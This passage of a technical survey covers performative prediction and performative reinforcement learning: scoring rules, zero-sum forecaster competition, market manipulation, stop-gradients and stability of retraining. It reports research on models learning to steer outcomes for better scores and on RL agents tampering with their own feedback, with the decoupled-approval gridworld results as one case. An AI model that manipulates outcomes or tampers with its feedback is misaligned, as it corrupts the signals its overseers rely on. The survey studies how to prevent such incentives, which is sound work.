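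Asking for a single forecast is no safer. If the unit gives extra care only when the predicted risk is above 70%, the forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 70%, and the patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of death.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can reward correct conditional forecasts in every case. Under any such rule, incorrect forecasts can score better by leading people to choose an action whose results are easier to predict than those of the action they would have chosen given correct forecasts.

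If the forecaster knows that the decision maker will take whichever action looks best, an alternative is to reward the forecaster mainly for good results. In the hospital example, the forecaster could receive one point if the patient survives, plus up to half a point for accuracy. Extra care raises the chance of survival by 0.7, so discouraging it would lose the forecaster 0.7 points on average, more than any gain in accuracy could return. This requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome and to know roughly how much better the best action is than the others.

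A decision maker could also choose actions at random and give more weight to the scores from rarely chosen actions. Every claim could then be tested. But the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it believes would save a patient.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and gives each a proper score minus the average score of the others. An action with predictable results raises everyone's score equally, so the increase cancels out. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

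The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster claims that 95% of patients would die even with extra care. If the other reports the true figure of 20%, the doctors provide the care and the second forecaster outscores the first by 0.56 on average. If a forecaster makes a bad action look good, the decision maker takes it and the error shows up in the results. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this.

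The same cancellation helps with the charity appeal. Two forecasters with equal influence both report 0.786 if the charity scores them separately. If it instead gives each forecaster their own score minus the other's, each does best by reporting 0.75, whatever the other reports.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network trained in the ordinary way, with credit for its effect on the decision, became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. One version, in which two slightly different predictions from the same network competed, worked faster than removing the network's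 effect on the decision from the training gradient.

Hudson's theory assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the method works outside a simple simulation. The actions also have to be specific, because a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose leaves the forecaster free to influence the choice of dish. Specific actions make for a long list, but Hudson shows that a decision maker can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half, so 1,000 options require about ten comparisons.

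### Markets of small traders

A prediction market can reduce each forecaster's influence instead of changing the question. In a simple model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market's forecast averages traders' reports, weighted by each trader's money. Each trader's maximum error is proportional to that weight, so a market of small traders comes close to a stable forecast.

One large trader can make the market's forecast inaccurate even if everyone else reports accurately. If a single trader has 80% of the weight and the rest belongs to very small traders, the market's forecast for the charity appeal is 0.80, while the true probability is 0.76. The small traders all report 0.76, so a reader would get a more accurate forecast by following them. But if donors also began to follow the small traders, they would gain the influence the large trader had.

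Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets that strictly limited how much each person could bet, as *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. Without those limits, individual traders may be able to bet enough to move prices. In the model of *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), later trades partly reverse a manipulated price, and manipulation is harder when there are more traders or when they agree more to begin with. But if traders adopt the market price as their own belief, the manipulated price doesn't revert at all.

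Traders can also influence an event without using their forecasts. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who buys a contract and then pushes the price in another market that determines whether the contract pays. Keeping traders' bets small would reduce what they could gain from this, but a proper scoring rule wouldn't prevent it. Ordinary measures of market health might not reveal the manipulation, because in the model the prediction market has no bid-ask spread and the other market becomes more liquid.

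## Which training rules reward a model for moving the outcome?

Exaggerating the charity's chances earns a better expected score, but a model trained on that score won't necessarily learn to exaggerate. Training improves a model through many small updates, and some common ways of computing them leave out the model's effect on the outcome.

### Accuracy and influence in the gradient

A model's performative risk is its loss on each possible example, weighted by that example's probability when the model is in use:

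PR(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ)

The parameters θ affect both the probability p_θ(z) and the loss, so the product rule of calculus splits the gradient into two terms. Replacing ∇p_θ with p_θ∇log p_θ, which is equal to it, turns both terms into averages over the model's own data:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], with z ~ D(θ)

The accuracy term, E[∇ℓ(z; θ)], is the change in expected loss when the data stay fixed. The influence term, E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], is the change in expected loss when the data shift but the loss on each example stays the same.

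For the charity appeal, the accuracy term is 2(p − q) and the influence term is 0.2(1 − 2p). The influence term is the forecast's influence, 0.2, times the forecaster's stake in success, 2p − 1, with the sign reversed because a lower loss is better.

| Report p | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |
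| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Gradient descent raises the report when the gradient is negative. A forecaster who follows only the accuracy term stops at 0.75. The influence term is still −0.1 at that point, so a forecaster who follows the full gradient continues to 0.833, where the two terms cancel.

The influence term can move a model toward an accurate prediction. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the data average εθ and the loss is half the squared error. Unless ε = 1, the prediction θ = 0 is both stable and optimal. If ε = 1.5, the accuracy term of the gradient is −0.5θ, so gradient descent on this term alone moves θ further from zero. The influence term is 0.75θ, which makes the full gradient 0.25θ, so descent on the full gradient moves θ back toward zero.

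### Learning from an outcome that has already happened

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at the observed outcome. Suppose the forecaster reports p = 0.75. If the appeal succeeds, the loss is (p − 1)², with a slope of −0.5. If it fails, the loss is p², with a slope of 1.5. Three quarters of appeals succeed after this report, so the average slope is zero and training does not push the report up or down on average. Each outcome depended partly on the report, but the gradient calculation treats the outcome as a fixed 1 or 0, so training does not reward the report for changing it.

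Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as a stop-gradient on the world. The name comes from a command in machine learning software that makes a program treat a quantity as a constant when it computes a gradient. They write it as ⊥. Let L(p, q) be the average loss of a report p when the event has probability q, and let f(p) be the event's probability after the report. Then the average of the gradients is

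E[∇ℓ(p, y)] = ∇L(p, ⊥f(p)) = 2(p − q)

while the gradient of the average is

∇E[ℓ(p, y)] = ∇L(p, f(p)) = 2(p − q) + 0.2(1 − 2p)

where y is the outcome and the right-hand sides are for the charity appeal. The order of the two operations matters because the average depends on p through f(p). A program that takes the gradient after seeing the outcome has lost that dependence. If the forecast can't affect the event, the two lines are equal.

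The stop-gradient is also present when the forecaster learns online, from one fresh outcome at a time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why such a learner still reaches the stable model when influence is weak enough for retraining to converge, by treating each update as a biased step on the data that the stable model would produce. For the charity, the slope on those data would be 2(p − 0.75), while the actual average slope is 1.6(p − 0.75). The bias shrinks to zero as the report approaches 0.75 and never reverses the direction of the step. If the steps also shrink at a suitable rate, the noise from individual outcomes averages out. Collecting more outcomes between deployments leads to the same stable model in fewer deployments, but usually takes more data.

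A gradient can't pass through real donors, so a forecaster trained on their responses gets the stop-gradient automatically. But if a developer trains the forecaster inside a differentiable simulation of the donors, standard software will carry the gradient through the simulated response and include the influence term unless the developer inserts a stop-gradient.

### Learning from the reward that followed a report

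A policy gradient works differently. The system samples a report from a policy, publishes it, observes the loss, and makes reports with low losses more likely. Let π_φ(p) be the probability of reporting p, where φ are the policy's parameters. The average loss is

Σ π_φ(p) PR(p)

and its gradient with respect to φ is

E[ℓ(p, y) ∇log π_φ(p)]

Each report is therefore scored by its performative risk, which already includes the donors' response. The update doesn't need a model of that response because it differentiates only the policy's own probabilities, which the program can compute exactly. The influence term above instead differentiates the probabilities of outcomes in the world, which are usually unknown.

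Suppose the forecaster reports 0.7 for half of the appeals and 0.8 for the other half. The success rates are 74% and 76% respectively, so 75% of all the appeals succeed. Scored on the pooled outcomes, either report would have an average loss of 0.19, so a forecaster who treated those outcomes as fixed would have no reason to prefer one. But scored on the outcomes each report produces, the average loss is 0.194 for 0.7 and 0.184 for 0.8. A policy gradient therefore makes 0.8 more likely. If the forecaster instead draws reports from a bell curve and adjusts its centre, the centre moves towards 0.833 (ignoring any draws below 0 or above 1).

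Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system can also find a performatively optimal report by learning a value for every report. It tries reports at random, records the average score that follows each one, and then chooses the report with the highest average.

Both methods can be very slow to detect the benefit of influence. The average losses after reports of 0.75 and 0.833 differ by only 0.0042, but the loss on a single appeal varies by half a point or more depending on whether the appeal succeeds. A forecaster who tried both reports would need about 29,000 appeals with each before the difference in average loss was twice its standard error.

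A policy gradient may also find only a local optimum. In the bank-run example, the best report is 1, with a loss of 0.054. A forecaster who starts at the honest report of 0.1 and tries only nearby reports drifts down to about 0.03, where the loss is 0.078 and the true probability of a run is about 0.08. A forecaster who learns from the gradient of the loss stays at 0.1.

Policy gradients reward a model only for the effect that the sampled report has on its own outcome. If donors reacted to the forecaster's average report rather than to the one for their own appeal, no single report would change its own outcome, and the policy gradient would settle at 0.75.

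### Estimating the influence term on purpose

A developer who wants the optimal model can also estimate how the data respond and add the missing influence term. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces a method for this called performative gradient descent. The developer has to know the general form of the data's distribution, for example that it is a bell curve, but not how its parameters depend on the model. After each deployment, the method estimates those parameters from the new data. It then compares recent changes in the parameters with changes in the model to estimate how the data respond, and uses that estimate to calculate the influence term.

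For the charity, the form is a yes-or-no event with an unknown probability. The forecaster reports 0.5, then takes an ordinary gradient step to 0.6. The success rate rises from 70% to 72%, so the estimated influence is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. At 0.6, the influence term is −0.04 and the accuracy term is −0.24. With a step size of 0.25, the next report is 0.67, and later reports approach 0.833. Repeated gradient descent with the same step size would make the next report 0.66.

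Izzo and colleagues show how much the missing influence term can matter, using the loss zθ and data z with mean a₀ + a₁θ. If a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 2, the gradient of the expected loss is the sum of an accuracy term, 1 + 2θ, and an influence term, 2θ. This sum is zero at the optimum, θ = −0.25. Repeated gradient descent uses only the accuracy term, so it goes to θ = −0.5, twice as far from zero.

The method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which rules out large neural networks unless the developer can describe the response more simply. It also depends on small differences between noisy measurements. With 1,000 appeals after each of the reports 0.5 and 0.6, the standard error would be about 0.2, roughly as large as the estimated influence of 0.2.

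Larger experiments give clearer estimates. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for cases where the data are the sum of a fixed random part and a response proportional to the model's parameters. The developer first deploys randomly chosen models, fits a line to the response, and collects baseline data by deploying a model with all parameters set to zero. The developer then simulates offline the data that each candidate would produce and picks the model with the lowest loss.

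The same idea works for the charity. The forecaster could report 0 for 1,000 appeals and 1 for another 1,000, find success rates near 60% and 80%, and calculate that 0.833 is the best report. The standard error of the estimated influence is now only 0.02. But the experiment misleads donors and adds about 425 to the total loss compared with reporting 0.75 throughout. The forecaster would need about 102,000 further appeals at 0.833 to recover that loss.

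Old records are sometimes enough to tell whether predictions influenced outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses the past prediction as one more input when learning to predict the outcome. It can work if the old predictions included some randomness or took only a few distinct values. If they were a smooth, deterministic function of the features, it may be impossible to tell from the records whether the prediction or the features caused the outcome.

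Trial-and-error methods assume much less about the response. A developer can make small random changes to a model, deploy each version, and estimate the slope of the performative risk from the losses. For example, reports of 0.7 and 0.8 give losses of 0.194 and 0.184, so the slope between them is −0.01/0.1 = −0.1, which is the full gradient at 0.75. More parameters mean more directions to test. To get within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters, the number of samples needed grows roughly as d²/Δ², compared with d/Δ for the two-stage method. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.01, that is a million samples compared with a thousand, ignoring constants.

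Miller and colleagues found a similar difference in the simulated bank from the 2020 paper. With weak influence, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Both ended with much higher accuracy than methods that seek a stable model. With very strong influence, where the theory gives no guarantee, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than before, but trial and error failed.

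The simulation suited the two-stage method because applicants responded as the method assumes. If the assumed form of the response is wrong, more data can't remove the resulting error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that a slightly wrong model can still be the better choice when data are scarce, because methods that don't assume a form learn slowly.

Small changes can't find the best model when the performative risk has several low points, so a developer may have to explore the whole range of models. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* reduces this exploration by using the data from each deployment to evaluate models that haven't been deployed. Suppose the forecaster has reported 0.75 for long enough to know the success rate, and knows that the influence is at most 0.2. On the existing records, a report x away from 0.75 would lose x² more than 0.75 does, but its effect on donors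 could lower its loss by at most 0.2x. Any report more than 0.2 away must therefore be worse than 0.75, so the forecaster can rule out everything below 0.55 or above 0.95 without trying it.

### Two meanings of regret

A guarantee of low regret can lead to different predictions depending on which outcomes the best rival faces.

Oesterheld and colleagues score each rival on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own reports. If reporting p makes the event's probability q, the best rival reports q, and the forecaster's expected regret under the squared score is (p − q)². They prove that, under mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average prediction error does. The forecaster may still switch between several honest forecasts.

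*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* instead scores each rival on the outcomes that rival would have produced. The resulting measure, performative regret, is the forecaster's performative risk minus the lowest possible performative risk, so it can stay low only if the forecaster gets close to the optimum.

| Constant report over 100 appeals | Regret with outcomes fixed | Performative regret |
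|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.833 | 0.44 | 0 |

A forecaster who always reports one of these numbers has no regret under one definition, but regret that grows forever under the other. So an algorithm that converges to a stable prediction usually fails the performative test, even if it qualifies as a no-regret algorithm under the other definition.

Oesterheld and colleagues also define regret more strictly than the work on stable mixtures, where the rival is a single unchanging model. Their rival can change its forecast every round and knows the event's probability after each report, though not the outcome. In the threshold example, where the event happens only after reports below one half, refitting to all past outcomes has little regret compared with any constant report. But a rival who knows each round's probability is always right in this example, so against their rival every forecaster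 has a regret of at least 0.25 per round.

### A stop-gradient for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also leave out the influence term. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this for systems that can tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the system samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and a supervisor rates the other, k. The update changes the probability of k according to the rating.

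Suppose one available action is to press a button that adds 10 points to every rating. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns the extra points, so the system learns to press it. With two independent actions, the points go to whatever action the system happened to ask about. If δ(k) is the honest rating and c is the number of points that the action a added, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)]

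The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the tampering has no effect on the average update. This proof holds only if the tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If an action could raise only the ratings of certain other actions, the two averages would not separate and the effect could remain.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a system collects apples and its feedback is stored in the positions of movable blocks. A system trained with standard reinforcement learning moved the blocks to tamper with its feedback in 78% of episodes and collected few apples. A policy gradient system trained on ratings of its own actions tampered in 18%, and the version with two independent actions tampered in 6%, the same rate as a system trained with feedback it couldn't alter. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore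 didn't require separating the actions. The ratings already reflected each action's long-term value, so training could optimize one step at a time and gave the system no incentive to seek out the blocks. The ratings also came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were more reliable than the ratings most real tasks would have.

A forecaster can use the same procedure by publishing one sampled report and scoring another against the outcome. If the forecaster samples 0.7 and 0.8 equally often, 75% of the appeals succeed, and the unpublished report has an average loss of 0.19 whether it is 0.7 or 0.8. The policy gradient no longer pushes the forecaster towards 0.8, and in general it leads to 0.75. Donors still respond to the published report, so the method doesn't recover the forecast that would be right if nobody read it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster with a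 smooth score doesn't need this procedure, because differentiating the score at the observed outcome has the same effect. The procedure is useful when the score has no gradient, such as when a supervisor only marks a forecast as good or bad.

### Is supervised learning safe and reinforcement learning not?

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can both reward a model for moving the outcome, but neither always does. Reinforcement learning gives no such reward if the outcome can't respond to the model's report. If the charity appeal's chance of success had been fixed at 75%, reports of 0.7 and 0.8 would have lost the same amount, and a policy gradient would have led to the honest report. Supervised learning rewards influence when the gradient passes through a simulated response, as it can in the offline stage of the two-stage method.

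Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained only on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes, because steering couldn't have improved its score. They prefer such models to ones that optimize their influence, but don't call them safe. Such a model may still settle on an honest forecast with bad consequences, such as a forecast that a bank run is probable. In new situations, a trained model may also pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

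*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested several training rules in simple settings where a model benefits from its influence only in the next round. In the supervised test, an inaccurate prediction of one quantity made another quantity easier to predict a round later. In the reinforcement learning test, cooperating lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round, but the training rule counted only the immediate reward. Plain gradient descent and a plain policy gradient almost never learned to exploit the delayed benefit, but they often did when an outer loop selected the best-performing learners.

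Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, sometimes failed the second test without any outer loop. Although it too counted only the immediate reward, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the system usually repeating its previous action. Most of its records of cooperating therefore came from rounds that followed cooperation and already had the extra point, which made cooperation look about as good as defection even though it lowered the immediate reward.

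## What does performative reinforcement learning add?

Many systems make a series of decisions instead of a single forecast. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and starting-state probabilities ρ. Its transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and its reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected total discounted reward. If γ = 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, the total is at most 10.

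In a navigation app, the state could be the junction a driver has reached and the action could be the next road to recommend, with higher rewards for shorter journeys. An MDP already lets each action affect later states and rewards, so it can describe a forecaster whose report changes how appealing that report is. But the transition function P and the reward function r stay fixed. One driver barely changes the traffic on a country road, whereas an app that sends thousands of drivers there slows the road for all of them. The reward for recommending the road then depends on the app's whole policy.

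Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed MDP with an environment map, which gives each deployed policy π its own MDP:

M(π) = (S, A, P_π, r_π, ρ)

The transitions and rewards can change with the policy, while the states S, actions A and starting probabilities stay the same. Examples include recommender systems that change who uses them and how, and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

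### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π′, M(π)) be the value of following policy π′ in the environment that π produces. A policy π_S is performatively stable if no other policy does better in its environment:

V(π_S, M(π_S)) ≥ V(π′, M(π_S)) for every π′

A policy π_O is performatively optimal if no other policy would do better in its own environment:

V(π_O, M(π_O)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every π′

An example from Mandal and colleagues has one state and two actions. Suppose a video service recommends new creators with probability θ and famous ones otherwise. The more often it recommends new creators, the less viewers enjoy them and the more they enjoy famous ones, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a new creator and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a famous one.

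| Probability of a new creator, θ | Reward for a new creator | Reward for a famous creator | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stable) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Recommending famous creators gives a higher reward than recommending new ones whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy never recommends new creators. The optimal policy recommends them a quarter of the time, because this raises the reward for recommending famous creators the rest of the time.

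A service at the optimum might appear to gain by changing its recommendations. At current rewards, recommending only famous creators would earn 0.55 instead of 0.525, but after the change the reward would fall to 0.5. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) studies this problem for self-improving agents and points out that even a reliable external check can approve the wrong update if deployment changes the world in which the update has to perform.

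### Retraining with a regularizer

The retraining method of Mandal and colleagues works with occupancy measures instead of policies. An occupancy measure d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is then a simple sum, Σ d(s, a) r(s, a). For d to be possible under the transitions P, the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

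Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a)

To turn d back into a policy, the learner takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state.

Occupancy measures make it easier to prove that a stable solution exists. The average of two optimal occupancy measures is always optimal, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees a stable occupancy measure whenever the rewards and transitions have finite sensitivity to d. Averaging two optimal policies may not give an optimal policy, because the average can reach states that one of them never visits and would handle badly.

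Finding a stable policy by retraining is harder. Suppose a navigation app sends a share θ of drivers down a country road, and the reward is 1 − θ for the country road and θ for the main road. An even split is stable. But if the app starts at θ = 0.9, the main road looks better, so the retrained app sends everyone there. The country road then looks better, so the next retraining sends everyone back, and the app keeps alternating forever. As with predictors that have a linear loss, this happens because the value is linear in d when rewards are held fixed, so the best policy is usually at an extreme.

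The remedy is again a penalty, here called a regularizer. In each round, the learner deploys its policy, observes the new rewards r_t and transitions P_t, and chooses the d that maximizes

Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

among those possible under P_t. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If each journey is a single decision (γ = 0), the app's next share is 0.5 − (θ − 0.5)/λ, as long as this is between 0 and 1. With λ = 2, the shares go from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.45, approaching an even split. Any λ above 1 works here.

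Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable solution of the regularized problem if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the most that the rewards and transitions can change per unit change in d. A change in the transitions also changes which occupancy measures are possible, so the proof can't reuse the 2020 argument for predictors as is. It uses the dual problem, which has a variable for each state's visiting constraint and a set of possible solutions that doesn't change.

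The condition is very demanding. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about two million, even if the total reward can't exceed 10. With a penalty that large, the rewards would have almost no influence on the policy.

Even a moderate penalty distorts the result. If the video service uses λ = 1 and γ = 0, retraining settles at θ = 0.417, where it earns 0.514. Recommending only famous creators would earn 0.583 in that environment, so the policy isn't stable by the original definition. Mandal and colleagues show that the shortfall compared with the best policy in the same environment is at most proportional to S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ alone is a million. They also bound the shortfall from the optimal policy, and both bounds go to zero as the environment stops responding.

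### Tests in a gridworld

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid where several agents steer one actor towards a goal. One agent, the principal, proposes a direction at each step. The others, called followers, can intervene, and if a majority do, the actor goes in the direction they choose. The penalty for entering a cell is 0.01 for most cells, 0.02 for some, and 0.5 for hazardous ones. Each follower also receives a penalty of 0.05 for intervening and plans with a slightly altered map of the grid.

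Only the principal retrained. After each change, the followers adopted a new policy that favoured better actions, and a parameter β set how sharply it favoured them. The followers were part of the principal's environment, so a high β made that environment respond abruptly.

With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, retraining with λ = 1 did not settle at β = 200. With β fixed at 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle faster. These values of λ are far below what the theorem would typically require. Taking one gradient step per round also worked if the steps were small but diverged if they were large.

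In a further test, the principal saw only sample runs of up to 100 steps. Unlike a predictor, it then had data only on the states its own policy visited, so the theorem for this case assumes that the deployed policy sometimes takes every action that the next policy will need. Over 20 repetitions, more runs per round brought the principal closer to a stable policy. The experiments tracked how much the occupancy measure changed between rounds, which shows whether retraining settled but not how good the final policy was.

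### Environments that adapt gradually

Users may take weeks to adjust to a new recommendation policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this delay by making each round's MDP depend on both the deployed policy and the previous MDP, much as Brown and colleagues did for predictors. If the previous MDP's effect is weak enough, keeping any one policy deployed leads to a single limiting MDP. A policy is stable if it is optimal in its own limiting MDP.

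They compare retraining every round, delayed retraining and a new method, mixed delayed retraining. Like delayed retraining, the new method keeps each policy for k rounds, but it uses data from all k rounds instead of only the last, with more from recent rounds. For example, if k = 3 and each round supplies 1.1 times as many samples as the one before, the last round supplies only 37% of the total.

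In theory, waiting to retrain is better than retraining every round when the environment depends strongly on its past but only weakly on the current policy. Waiting then requires a much smaller λ, so the regularizer distorts the policy less. Mixing data from different rounds reduces the number of samples needed from each round. This helps most when the environment changes slowly, because older data are still nearly up to date.

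Rank and colleagues tested the schedules in a version of the gridworld with one follower, who moved only part of the way to a new policy each round. Mixed delayed retraining settled fastest, whether the follower moved halfway or 15% of the way each round. But in Brown and colleagues' simulated bank, waiting took more rounds overall. The bank had the whole distribution each round, whereas the gridworld learner had 1,000 noisy sample runs per round and could collect more while waiting. The gridworld experiment again measured only how close each trial was to its own end point, averaged over 20 trials.

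### Large state spaces

These results treat each state separately, which is impractical for a recommender system with millions of possible user histories. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) describe each state and action with D features. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features, and only the coefficients change with the policy.

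Their regularizer penalizes the policy's total features instead of its visits to individual states. Two occupancy measures with the same total features receive the same penalty, so retraining could settle on the wrong one. The proof therefore assumes that any two possible occupancy measures differ noticeably in their total features. It also requires the transitions to respond weakly to the policy, however large λ is, whereas in the original theorem a large enough λ could offset any finite sensitivity.

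In return, the number of samples per round grows with D⁵ and doesn't depend on the number of states. The earlier bound grew with S⁶. With ten features and a million states, D⁵ is 10⁵ and S⁶ is 10³⁶.

### Reaching the optimal policy

Retraining misses the optimum because it holds the environment fixed. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, split any policy's shortfall from the optimum into two parts:

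[V(π_O, M(π_O)) − V(π_O, M(π))] + [V(π_O, M(π)) − V(π, M(π))]

The second part is what the learner would gain by switching to the optimal policy if the environment stayed the same. The first part is the further gain when the environment responds to the switch. For the video service at its stable policy, the second part is zero because both kinds of creator earn 0.5. The whole shortfall of 0.025 comes from the first part, which retraining does not account for.

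The method of Basu and colleagues adds the missing effects to the policy gradient. If R is the total discounted reward of a run, the full gradient can be written as

∇V = E[R Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)] + E[Σ γᵗ ∇r_π(s_t, a_t)] + E[R Σ ∇log P_π(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the others account for the policy's effect on rewards and transitions. For the video service, the first term is −0.4θ, which pushes θ down to zero. The second is 0.2 − 0.4θ, and the third is zero because there is only one state. The sum, 0.2 − 0.8θ, is zero at the optimum, θ = 0.25.

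To compute the extra terms, the learner has to know or estimate how rewards and transitions depend on the policy. The convergence proof assumes softmax policies (a standard form), linear rewards, and transitions from a common family of distributions. Even then, it only guarantees a value within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most that much, so every policy already meets the guarantee. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. In tests on standard performative environments, it earned a higher average return than retraining, including the mixed delayed version of retraining.

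Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid modelling the response. Their method is zeroth-order, meaning it uses only the values of policies, not their gradients. Like the trial-and-error methods for predictors, it makes small random changes to the policy, measures each version's value in the environment that version produces, and estimates the full gradient from these values. In each state, it then moves the policy slightly towards the action with the largest estimated gradient.

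The proof assumes that the environment has finite sensitivity, that its response changes smoothly as the policy changes, and that every policy visits every state often enough. The objective also includes a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularization. If this bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's response, any policy where the gradient offers no improvement is optimal for the regularized objective. The method can then get within δ of the regularized optimum with a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/δ⁴. For δ = 0.01, that is 100 million evaluations, ignoring constants.

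Chen and Huang tested this in an environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Both their method and retraining started with a policy that gave every action equal probability. Every action then earned the same reward, 0.25, so retraining never changed the policy. A policy that always took the same action would have earned 1. The new method found better policies, but it evaluated about 800,000 policies in the process.

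But the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's condition. If it did, the starting policy would have to be optimal, because by symmetry the gradient gives no direction of improvement there, and that policy isn't optimal. The method probably moved away from it because it always moves towards the action with the largest estimated gradient, even when the estimates differ only by tiny errors.

### Local and global stability of mixtures

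If the environment can respond abruptly, a single stable policy may not exist. Farina and Perdomo solved the same problem for predictors by drawing a model at random from a mixture. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether this also works for policies. The learner draws a policy from a mixture μ at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

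The direct equivalent of Farina and Perdomo's definition is global stability. A mixture is globally stable if its global gap is zero:

max over π′ of E[V(π′, M(π)) − V(π, M(π))], with π ~ μ

The rival π′ faces the environments that the mixture's policies produced. The difference in value between a rival and a deployed policy in the same environment is

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d^{π′}(s) Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q^π(s, a)

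Here d^{π′}(s) is the discounted share of time the rival spends in state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a there and then following π. The local gap replaces d^{π′}(s) with d^π(s), the share of time the deployed policy spends there. A mixture with no local gap is locally stable, meaning a small step towards any rival brings no first-order gain. A large change might still help, because it could take the learner to states the deployed policies rarely reach.

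Mandal proves that a learner can always reach local stability to any accuracy, even if the environment responds abruptly. The learner first gives all actions equal probability. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of each action in each state by exp(ηwQ), then rescales the probabilities in each state to sum to 1. Here η is a step size, w is the share of time spent in that state, and Q is the action's expected total reward. An equal mixture of the first T policies has a local gap of at most a constant times 1/√T.

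### The survival chain

Global stability can be impossible, even for mixtures. Mandal proves this with an example called the survival chain, which the AI model Fable 5 generated. The learner chooses action 1 or action 2 at each of H stages. Action 1 is safe in environment A, action 2 is safe in environment B, and the wrong choice risks permanent failure. A learner that gets through every stage earns a reward of 1 per step from then on. Each policy gets whichever environment it is less likely to survive.

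Suppose there are two stages and the unsafe action always fails. The learner mixes equally between two policies, both very close to even odds at each stage. One slightly favours action 1 and so gets environment B, and the other slightly favours action 2 and so gets environment A. The table compares even odds with two alternatives in those environments.

| Policy | Survival in A | Survival in B | Average |
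|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at both stages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Action 1, then even odds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Action 1 at both stages | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Changing the policy at only one stage doesn't help, because the gain in one environment cancels the loss in the other. The local gap can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero. But a policy that chooses action 1 at both stages doubles the average chance of survival, because it succeeds at both stages in the same environment.

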